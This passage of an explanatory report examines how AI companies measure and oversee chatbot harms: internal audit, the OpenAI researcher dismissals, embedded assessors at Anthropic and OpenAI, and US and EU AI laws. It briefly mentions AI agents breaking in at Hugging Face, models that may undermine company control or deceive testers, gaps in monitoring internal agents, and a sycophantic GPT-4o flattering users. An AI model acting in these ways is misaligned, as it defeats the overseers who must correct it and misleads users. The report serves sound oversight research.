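With the narrower denominator, staff can find harmful cases with much less reading. A random 1,000 of all conversations would contain one harmful case on average, while a random 1,000 of those about product use would contain 20. One person could read a sample of 1,000 in about 33 hours. The rate would also no longer fall just because the company added parcel tracking. However, software has to sort the conversations by topic and will miss some about product use, so staff should also read a smaller sample of the rest.

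The company's plan might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Metric | Conversations with advice that could injure someone who followed it, even if the chatbot adds "check the label" |
| Denominator | Conversations about using, mixing or storing products; the safety team also reports the estimated monthly number of harmful ones |
| Data source | 1,000 random transcripts a month from the raw logs, plus 500 from conversations on other topics |
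| Threshold | Ten or more harmful conversations in the 1,000 |
| Response | Within 24 hours, human staff take over all questions about mixing products |
| Review date | Three months after launch, or sooner if customers start using the chatbot in a new way |
| Owner | The head of the safety team, by name, with a named deputy |

The sample will reach this threshold more than 99% of the time if the true rate is 2%, and in about 3% of months, by chance, if the true rate is 0.5%. If the true rate is 1%, the sample will reach it only slightly more than half the time, so the company should set its threshold well below any rate it would find intolerable.

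Companies often don't decide how they will respond to bad scores. The researcher who asked whether her colleagues would pull a product over them told van der Maden and colleagues that the best answer she got was "we'll monitor for trends". Of the 19 practitioners, 17 had trouble turning results into improvements, partly because a low score doesn't show whether the fault lies in the instructions, the search system or the model. The cleaning company's response avoids this difficulty because staff can take over the dangerous questions before anyone has found the cause.

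*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) proposes questions for assessors that cover many of the same topics. Assessors would ask a company's leaders who is monitoring the system, what the risk thresholds are and what would cause them to shut it down. They would ask developers how they chose their metrics. A company with a written plan could answer these questions by giving assessors the plan.

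### Changing the plan without hiding the change

New kinds of harm will appear, so the company must be able to change its plan. It should record changes in a dated log whose entries nobody can delete. Each entry should give the change, the reason, the names of the people who proposed and approved it, and whether they had already seen the results it would affect. Clinical trials allow changes to a registered outcome on similar terms. A change made after a month of poor results deserves closer review, though it may be justified.

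Suppose the safety team finds 20 harmful conversations in March's sample. In April the company decides that a wrong answer is harmless if the chatbot also tells the customer to check the label. The team finds 15 harmful conversations in April under the new definition, an apparent fall of 25%. Labelling both samples both ways might give a different picture:

| Definition of harm | March | April |
|---|---|---|
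| Old | 20 | 22 |
| New | 14 | 15 |

Neither definition shows an improvement, and the small rises could easily be due to chance. Using both definitions for three months would add little work, because staff can read each transcript once and record two labels.

Anyone should be able to tighten the plan immediately, for example by adding a metric, and get approval afterwards. Loosening it should require prior approval from someone outside the product team. People may disagree about whether a change tightens or loosens the plan, since the April definition could be a sincere attempt at accuracy. A simple rule is to apply the new definition to old samples and count the change as loosening if it lowers the reported harm.

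Some companies have started to keep such records. The researcher who asked about poor scores worked on a team that wrote "metrics cards" to standardise definitions across products. She wanted a record of why the team chose each measure. She also said "people are not used to documenting things".

### What makes an internal check real

The safety team can't check the product team if the product team controls its data, time and money. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on issues such as the fairness, privacy and safety of AI products. In many of these studies, practitioners had to work within timelines and budgets that model developers or product teams had set. Some had time only for superficial tests of bias. Direct access to the raw data makes the safety team less dependent on the product team,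 but the safety team also needs its own budget.

The monitoring team's leader should not report to the head of product, who could otherwise block a promotion or press for a gentler finding. Even skilled people give way when they have less standing. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Melissa Valentine of Stanford described data scientists who worked closely with users but had less authority than others on their team. They had to compromise on methods of analysis they thought important. JPMorgan's model reviewers also lacked the standing that banking regulators consider part of "effective challenge".

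Pay can undermine the check too. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 product managers for *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, and one said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". The company should not tie safety staff's pay to shipping products or to a low harm rate. Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, told the National Academies workshop that rewarding people for being accident-free can encourage them not to report accidents.

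The safety team needs some power to delay a launch. It could hold a release until the chief executive overrules the hold in writing, with a copy to the board. The launch could still go ahead, but the chief executive would be on record as responsible for it.

Finally, staff must be able to disagree without risking their jobs. The company could give them a direct route to the board and have directors review any dismissal from the safety team. This wouldn't remove every obstacle, because people also keep quiet for fear of seeming incompetent or negative, as Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School told the same workshop.

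### The three lines model and internal audit

Most listed companies already divide responsibility for risk using the three lines model. The first line makes and sells the product and remains responsible for managing its risks. The second line advises, monitors and challenges the first. The third line, internal audit, takes no part in running the business. It checks whether the company's risk management works and reports directly to the board. At the cleaning company, the product team would be the first line, the safety team the second and an internal auditor the third.

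Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that developers of the most capable models should have all three. Outside directors work part-time and depend on information from executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. In Schuett's account, a chief risk officer tells the board how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust that report. For example, the safety team might report 20 harmful conversations in a sample of 1,000. The auditor might then discover that the software that sorts conversations by topic misses a third of the questions about chemicals.

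Schuett notes that the people who develop a model often also test it during training. They have strong incentives to release it quickly and may play down worrying results, consciously or not. Staff may also comply only superficially with a promise to pause development, because a pause would be expensive. Internal auditors could attend the meetings where staff discuss test results, interview people and check documents. They could also take whistleblowers' complaints to the board without spreading dangerous technical details outside the company.

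Studies in other industries have linked internal audit to stronger financial controls and better fraud prevention, but this may be because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors. Schuett acknowledges that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors, and that few people know both auditing and AI. Adding a third line could also lead people to assume that someone else has done the checking. One product manager interviewed by Smith et al. trusted that colleagues had already approved an AI tool as responsible, because so many teams had to look at it.

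When Schuett wrote, none of the leading AI developers seemed to have an internal audit function. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) discusses practical questions, such as how to balance auditors' independence against the need to protect secrets, and how often to audit. A yearly audit would be too infrequent to assess each version of a chatbot that changes every week, but it could establish whether the safety team had drawn its samples properly and whether anyone had loosened the plan without approval.

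### How far practice is from this

More than 120 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed mention that companies often give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. In one study, many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a software toolkit without understanding them, then tried to justify their model with the ones they picked. Since 2023, however, researchers have found more companies with dedicated staff and established procedures for testing fairness, and some practitioners' performance targets now include good documentation. Most of this evidence comes from interviews, largely with people in the United States and Europe.

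Smith and colleagues also surveyed 303 people in jobs related to product management. Of these, 25.4% had audited generative AI tools, and 14.2% had tested them by deliberately trying to make them fail. About 37% named a lack of incentives as an obstacle to responsible use. The survey included people who only used AI tools at work, so it doesn't show what share of AI products are audited.

The survey gives some evidence that company rules matter. Respondents whose company had a policy on generative AI had about 14 times the odds of having done such adversarial testing. The difference in the share of people is smaller than the difference in odds. If 5% of people without a policy had tested a tool this way, about 43% of people with one would have. The policies may not have caused the difference, because companies that care about safety may be more likely both to write policies and to run tests.

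Large companies have trouble choosing metrics too. *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2024) studied Microsoft teams that were adding language models to their products. Citing this study, Van der Maden and colleagues report that 46.5% chose metrics ad hoc and only 36.3% had proper ways to evaluate their systems. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of earlier work, found that companies often split responsibility for monitoring among several groups without making clear who is accountable.

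### Objections to dividing the duties

A product team could reasonably object that people who don't know the product will choose worse metrics. The Microsoft study supports a compromise. In that study, 57% of participants had created custom metrics by working repeatedly with colleagues and consulting experts, and nearly all of them were satisfied with the results. But the experts only advised the teams and did not overrule them, so the finding supports collaboration better than outside control. Product teams can also miss problems themselves. One practitioner told van der Maden and colleagues that a young Black woman had found his team's chatbot patronising, a problem nobody on the team had noticed.

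Checks can also slow urgent repairs. If an update would cut the number of conversations in which the chatbot gives harmful advice from 1,000 a month to 500, a five-day delay would allow about 80 more. The company should therefore let engineers block a dangerous topic at once and have the safety team review the change afterwards. Replacing the whole model is riskier, because a new model can fix one fault and introduce others. The company could give the new model to 5% of customers first while the safety team reads a sample of their conversations.

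Too much monitoring can be counterproductive. In *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, Naveed (2025) surveyed 91 practitioners, who reported that alert thresholds were hard to set and that monitoring added to their workload and caused alert fatigue. The cleaning company would do better with one or two harm metrics that trigger a definite response than with 30 that staff learn to ignore.

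A harder objection to answer is that a safety team shares the interests of the company that employs it. Separate pay and a separate reporting line make its members less dependent on the product team, but the company can still dismiss them.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 the public learned that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not publicly identify the information.

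The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, disputed this in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to three of the company's safety oversight bodies. They wrote that they had acted within the working norms of the time. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI brought in to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with it. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI models and, according to the letter, had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believed the three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term corporate interests.

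In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), three fired OpenAI employees alleged that the company had used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denied this.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI has a legitimate need to protect secrets, since details of its models or security could help an attacker. An important safety role doesn't excuse leaking them. But if the researchers' account is correct, the company punished people for cooperating with outsiders, even though such cooperation makes internal monitoring more credible.

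Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them, the case could discourage others. Korbak et al. wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak up and no longer knew where the limits were. Safety staff will probably have fewer conversations with outside evaluators if they can't tell which ones might get them fired.

Clear written rules on what staff may share, and with whom, would protect both the company's secrets and its employees. Independent review of each dismissal would also help. JPMorgan's directors wanted the board's risk committee to approve any firing of the chief risk officer. OpenAI's directors could similarly review dismissals of safety researchers, although their own company would have a stake in the dispute.

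## Outside assessors at AI companies

An AI company can decide what an outside assessor's staff see, even though it can't fire them. Until recently, most assessors tested models from outside the company before release and learned little about how the developer trained, used and monitored them. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to host embedded assessors, who would work inside the company with nearly the same access as an employee. Both promises were voluntary, and the terms that followed differ considerably.

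### What each company agreed to

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help people misuse AI. It therefore lets outsiders examine the material and report their conclusions. The six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require them to remove some sensitive information. Anthropic's other assessors, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and narrower rights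 to publish.

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has its own subject:

| Assessor | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the company's control over them | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, has preliminary agreement |
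| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests detect problems such as deception | Six weeks from early December |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

The two companies' terms differ most in how much the assessors can see:

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves Transluce's individual staff |
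| Who pays | METR takes no fee; Anthropic provides computing, equipment and workspace | METR and Transluce take no fee; OpenAI provides Transluce with computing, equipment and workspace |
| What the assessor may see | Internal tools and systems, much as an employee would | Selected models, records and staff |
| Who sets the questions | Anthropic promised a broad role, covering its safety commitments, incidents and the alignment of its models | OpenAI and each assessor agree on a subject |
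| Who controls publication | METR, subject to redactions | The assessors, subject to redactions and, for Transluce, a ban on results about internal-only models |
| Who must act on the findings | METR can't require Anthropic to act | The assessors can't require OpenAI to act, but Transluce's full findings go to a board committee |

OpenAI has a legitimate reason to approve who enters its offices, since a careless or dishonest assessor could leak its secrets. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says OpenAI can screen staff for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI could also use this power to keep out a known critic, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether it had.

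Goodfire may be the least independent of the four. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks its work looks much like a contractor's, because OpenAI's own researchers are its main audience. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a sign of independence, but Goodfire still has a reason to stay on good terms with such a rich possible buyer. Its work could still make OpenAI's models safer, but it shouldn't count as an audit.

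### How far OpenAI's terms fall short of its promise

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access", but Transluce writes that its own access is not comparable. It will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with some of the company's alignment tests and many records of past training and testing. It can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to agree. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions, which gives OpenAI at least some reason not to refuse.

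The rules on talking to staff are tighter than those on documents. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve the company before having a substantive conversation.

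Suppose an engineer wants to tell Apollo that a team switched off a monitor to meet a deadline. The confirmation rule could stop Apollo from publishing a false rumour. But unless OpenAI had approved the engineer in advance, Apollo would have to involve the company before discussing the matter in any depth. Many people in that position would say nothing, especially as OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers only weeks earlier in a dispute partly about contact with an outside assessor.

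Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed really allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Interviews matter, she said, because employees "tell you what you're missing". One of the dismissed researchers, Tomek Korbak, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to retreat from quietly. Korbak has a grievance against the company but knows the subject well from serving as its technical contact for two outside assessors.

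OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that assessors are getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims under review. Both sides may be right, because an assessor can see everything relevant to an agreed question and still miss a problem that nobody thought to include. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

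Even limited access can be useful. Outside testers found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents, and the company has provisionally agreed to let METR test that monitoring again.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models could keep the most important findings from the public. Suppose Transluce found that a released model deceived its testers in one of 200 trials, and that a more powerful model used inside OpenAI did so in one of ten. The public report would contain only the first figure. The board's Safety and Security Committee would receive both, and Transluce can also take disagreements about access or redactions to that committee. But the public couldn't tell whether the directors had ignored information they needed to act on.

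Transluce plans to document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum conditions for assessments. A common format would let readers compare assessments, including conditions that a company would prefer not to advertise. The format would be less useful if only assessors with good working conditions filled it in.

### From a veto to redactions

Control over publication has changed across METR's reviews of Anthropic. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic showed METR its report with and without redactions and asked for public comment on them. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were good, whether it had balanced its interests fairly against the public's, and whether the missing material affected any of METR's disagreements. METR found the redactions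 small and reasonable, but recommended that Anthropic summarise one omission, about how much more computing power had gone into a newer model. Anthropic then added some details.

Anthropic could veto METR's entire review of its February 2026 risk report. METR disclosed this in an appendix and said it wanted to limit companies to redactions in future. Anthropic did not use the veto and removed nothing. Over about a month, METR sent the company a list of disagreements, then a draft, then two versions of its review. The second version dropped one significant criticism and one minor one because METR expected Anthropic to correct its report.

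Good reviews often work this way, and METR explained what it had dropped. But an assessor that knows the company can suppress its work has a reason to soften a criticism before anyone asks, and readers can't tell whether it did. METR had some protection because Anthropic let it say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if the review had never appeared.

By November Anthropic had given up the veto. It could still redact non-public information, but METR could tell readers when Anthropic had done so and whether the missing material was important. METR also had much more access to the company than before. Bot Mutiny reports that METR held about 15 interviews and worked there for 11 weeks with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR could publish its main conclusions about how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but Anthropic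 removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

The company said it withheld the confidential details because rival developers could use them to move faster. METR said some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what it had agreed to leave out, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Mowshowitz, the missing material included an analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further progress. He called for Congress to obtain the full report, but also praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation at all.

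Anthropic could have suppressed the review that appeared in full, but not the one that was published without much of its evidence. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of an assessor's independence. An assessor who sees only public documents will have nothing to redact. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four developers, the redactions removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where noted in the report. That report covered the risks from AI agents inside the companies, while the November assessment used data on how Anthropic improves its models, which rivals would value far more.

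A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic to justify the redactions in METR's report on the company. Pip White, who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December and refused to give the committee the full report or the missing information. White accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess" (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

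Anthropic's reason for not publishing the missing pages has some merit. If they explain how to speed up AI research, publishing them could make every developer faster, which is the danger METR was investigating. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same reason. A second assessor with the same access could check METR's work without publication by examining the evidence confidentially and saying whether it reached the same conclusions, much as engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated the pollution auditors' measurements.

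### Is METR independent enough?

The more evidence a company withholds, the more readers must rely on the assessor's judgement, and therefore on the assessor's independence. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded assessors to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejected the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and answered the title's question with "No".

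Gyges's most serious objection concerns personal ties. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. Few people understand frontier AI, and many of them know one another, so any expert assessor would have some of these ties. But the experiments on auditors suggest that people can favour a side without noticing it, and friendship seems at least as likely to cause this as the imaginary client in those experiments.

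Some of the ties are financial. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, funded the organisation that METR split off from. According to Gyges, Coefficient Giving's main donors are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving financed. Gyges suspects that the money was always likely to reach METR, but concedes having no proof.

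METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers. It has many other donors, including foundations and the UK's AI Security Institute, and promises to disclose any conflict of interest it can't remove. However, the donation rule on its website mentions employees but not investors. METR also uses large amounts of free computing from AI companies. Gyges points out that these companies sell the same computing and values METR's share in the millions of dollars. METR can hardly test a model without running it, but it also uses the free computing for research and engineering.

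Gyges also thinks METR is too small, with about 35 employees to watch a company of thousands. The November assessment took about six person-months. That was enough to investigate a single question well, but would not have been enough to notice, for example, that Anthropic's biological weapons filters were missing 133 million contractor conversations, unless someone had thought to look.

Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, an objection that no policy at METR can remove. METR doesn't need Anthropic's money, but it does need access, which gives it findings to publish and makes its work valuable to donors and governments. Losing access could therefore hurt METR much as losing a client hurts an audit firm. A bank, by contrast, can't expel its government supervisors, although their legal powers don't guarantee results. The examiners who monitored JPMorgan closely still failed to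 follow up on its traders' breaches.

METR's conduct since September is evidence against the strongest form of this criticism, because an assessor that only wanted to please its host would not have published such critical reviews of Anthropic's August risk report. But METR agreed each time with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low, so nobody has yet seen how Anthropic would treat an assessor that called its models too dangerous to use.

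### The case for publishing the evidence

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra argues that readers would have less need to trust METR if they could see what it saw. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view. Cotra thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and a good score may only mean that a model has learned to pass the test. Cotra therefore thinks assessors should act more like scientists, looking for new evidence and publishing as much of it as they can.

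Cotra sees three benefits. Companies could learn from one another's safety work, which they now describe in too little detail for others to copy. Outside scientists, who could be harmed by a catastrophe but gain less than company staff from moving fast, could join the debate about standards. People could also judge the assessors. If assessors publish only their verdicts, a lenient assessor can look the same as a rigorous one, and a company could hire the lenient one without outsiders being able to tell.

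Cotra accepts that redactions and limited staff will keep assessors from publishing everything. METR's report on the break-in at Hugging Face, for instance, described its methods but left out its code and the instructions it gave AI models. Six weeks after Cotra's essay, METR's assessment of Anthropic fell much further short of the ideal.

White's letter is in effect Anthropic's reply to this argument, although it doesn't mention Cotra. The two positions conflict less over how a company monitors its AI agents, or how often they misbehave, because the company could disclose this without helping rivals build stronger models, although some details might help an attacker. Evidence about how quickly AI speeds up research is harder to separate from the methods that produce the speed-up. A blanket right to redact "non-public information" covers both kinds of evidence. Companies and assessors could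 agree in advance which kinds of safety evidence the company is not allowed to redact.

### Proposals for better arrangements

Researchers have suggested several ways to strengthen the terms on which assessors work. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, sets out four levels of assurance, ranging from time-limited audits to continuous checks designed to work even if a company tries to deceive the auditor. The levels would stop a company from presenting a six-week visit as equal to permanent supervision. The paper also recommends that auditors depend less on the companies they audit. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, runs a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing and would gain influence if the idea spread.

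GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by Charnock, Williams and colleagues, is closer to what Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to do. It recommends that assessors examine at least how a company monitors its internal AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models are aligned. It also calls for continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear route for raising urgent problems. OpenAI's agreements cover parts of this, but the one with Apollo lasts four months and the one with Transluce six weeks. A company could also time such short visits to suit itself. GovAI is a nonprofit research group, so it has more interest in influence than in fees.

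Apollo Research will test four specific claims at OpenAI: that training did not encourage models to undermine the company's control, that demanding tests do not provoke them to do so, that they have not tried to do so during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. Such definite claims partly answer Cotra's objection to vague ones. They also make it harder for a company to change what is being tested after seeing the results, as pre-specification does in a clinical trial.

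Whoever writes the claims decides which dangers are assessed. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o could have satisfied all four claims while flattering users into delusions, because it wasn't trying to undermine anyone's control. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also lists earlier joint research with OpenAI, including tests of the company's methods for preventing models from scheming. That work gives Apollo's staff useful knowledge, but they may find it awkward to conclude that methods they studied with OpenAI don't work.

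*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also published its preferences, naming four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow, including giving the company time to fix problems before publication. This delay is sensible when a report describes a weakness that attackers could use, but less so for a finding about how the company governs itself, because a quick fix could make the published report look out of date.

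Kalkar and colleagues propose that companies pay into a pooled fund and not choose their assessors. Suppose five developers each paid $4 million a year, and an independent body used the $20 million to assign assessors at random. An assessor that embarrassed one developer would be just as likely to get work the following year. The reformed pollution audits in Gujarat also combined pooled pay with random assignment.

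Assessors who moved between AI companies could carry secrets from one to another, and the companies might object for that reason, but METR already has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. A shortage of assessors is a bigger obstacle. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Her point is sound, although Hugging Face has an interest in how people define a good assessor because it is in early talks to assess Anthropic. A lottery among four organisations with different skills could easily send an expert in one kind of test to investigate something else.

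A pooled fund would help most where an assessor depends on fees from the companies it assesses. METR and Transluce take no such fees, but they would still need a company's permission to get access. The body running the fund would therefore also need the power to make a developer give access to the assessor it selected, and to stop the developer from ending the assessment early.

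## What the law leaves companies to define

An AI company can dismiss an outside assessor it invited, unless a law requires the company to accept outside checks. By December 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had passed rules for developers of the most powerful AI models, but only Illinois required a yearly outside audit, starting in 2028. Under all of these rules, developers choose most of the thresholds that determine whether a model counts as dangerous.

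| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who defines the metric and sets the threshold | Who checks | What can follow a failure | Is an outside audit compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developer | State attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 | Developer | State attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | No |
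| Illinois SB 315 | Signed; takes effect in January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Developer | An auditor the developer hires; state attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Yes, every year |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026; they phase in by 2028 and 2029 | Neither law sets any for developers | A state agency vets verifiers and registers auditors | No penalty for developers | No; they regulate only those who offer the service |
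| Federal FRONTIER Act | Proposed; sent to House committees in July 2026 | Developer, within federal minimum rules; for the largest developers, a licensed verifier proposes the metrics | An auditor; for the largest developers, also the verifier | Up to $1 million per violation per day; emergency suspension of a model | Yes, if it passes |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Most duties postponed to December 2027 | Provider | Usually the provider; national authorities | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Only for some systems |
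| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Enforceable since August 2026 | Developer | The European Commission; outside evaluators under a voluntary code | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover; limits on sale | No, but the code asks for outside evaluation |

### "Trust but verify" in California

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill on frontier models and convened a group of experts to propose an alternative, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) set out the group's principles, which it summed up as "trust but verify". SB 53 became law in September 2025.

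SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the clause on thresholds in full. The law does not set its own threshold for model capabilities.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that the state trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence because they have much of the technical expertise, while public bodies check their claims. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for false or misleading statements, and a state department recommends updates to the law every year (McGuireWoods, 2025).

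The attorney general can hold a company to its promises but can't make it promise more. A developer that promises to have ten biologists test each new model but uses only five has violated its framework and could face a penalty. If it had promised five, it would have complied.

New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act with an audit requirement. The requirement was removed after months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry, according to *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

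### What an Illinois auditor will check

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as the first state law to make developers hire an independent auditor. The audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028, which gives would-be auditors about a year and a half to build the necessary skills, as MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out.

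Under the Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor examines whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. The auditor also assesses internal controls, such as whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real power, but doesn't judge whether the thresholds are any good. An auditor with the same task at the coffee company in Singapore could have confirmed that the automatic gate checked all 100 conversations without objecting that the gate couldn't fail an order with the wrong items.

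The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as factories did in Gujarat before the reforms there. Neither can have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the auditor may still hope to be hired again the next year, and the law doesn't require anyone to repeat the auditor's measurements.

The auditor sees unredacted documents, but the attorney general, the only official who can sue, is entitled only to a redacted copy of the report. The developer must describe and justify what it removed, as far as secrecy allows. The audit duty applies only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, so the maximum penalty for a first violation, $1 million, would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any of them. A company might worry more about bad publicity from a critical audit.

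SB 315 also covers only catastrophes, meaning a single incident that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage. If the cleaning company's chatbot put 40 customers in hospital every month in separate incidents, the injuries would never meet this definition. The California and New York laws are similarly narrow.

### Rules for those who offer to verify

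California's two laws of September 2026 regulate AI verifiers and auditors but don't require developers or anyone else to use them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) explains that SB 813 lets a state agency designate verifiers that can show expertise, independence and documented methods. AB 1405 sets up a public register that AI auditors must join by 2029.

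Such rules could still be useful. A hospital buying an AI system could ask for a review by a designated verifier, and a bad verifier could lose business. But a developer that expects an unfavourable review can choose not to commission one.

Under a pilot scheme Connecticut passed in May 2026, the state may approve up to five verifiers. A company that passes a verifier's checks can use the result as supporting evidence if someone sues it. That should attract more companies, but it also gives them a reason to look for the most lenient verifier. Connecticut limits this problem by setting the risk standards itself.

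### A federal bill that moves the metric

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before the US House of Representatives, would limit the largest developers' choice of metrics. They would still identify their own risk thresholds, but a new official in the Commerce Department would write minimum rules for their frameworks. An auditor would check each year whether the developers had complied.

The bill goes further for "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether it had kept its promises and whether its precautions were adequate. To get a licence, the verifier would submit the metrics and methods it planned to use, and the official would have to find every element adequate. At least every six months, the verifier would send a report to the government and the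 developer at the same time.

The standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which leaves much to the verifier's judgment. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and might cause a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. If the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes, but if the chance is one in 100, it is $100 billion and the model fails. Nobody can yet measure such chances well enough to tell those two cases apart.

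Developers would also choose among the licensed verifiers, so a verifier with stricter metrics could lose clients. The bill has some protection against this. The government could order another assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, and a verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. But people harmed in a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, which removes one reason for verifiers to be careful.

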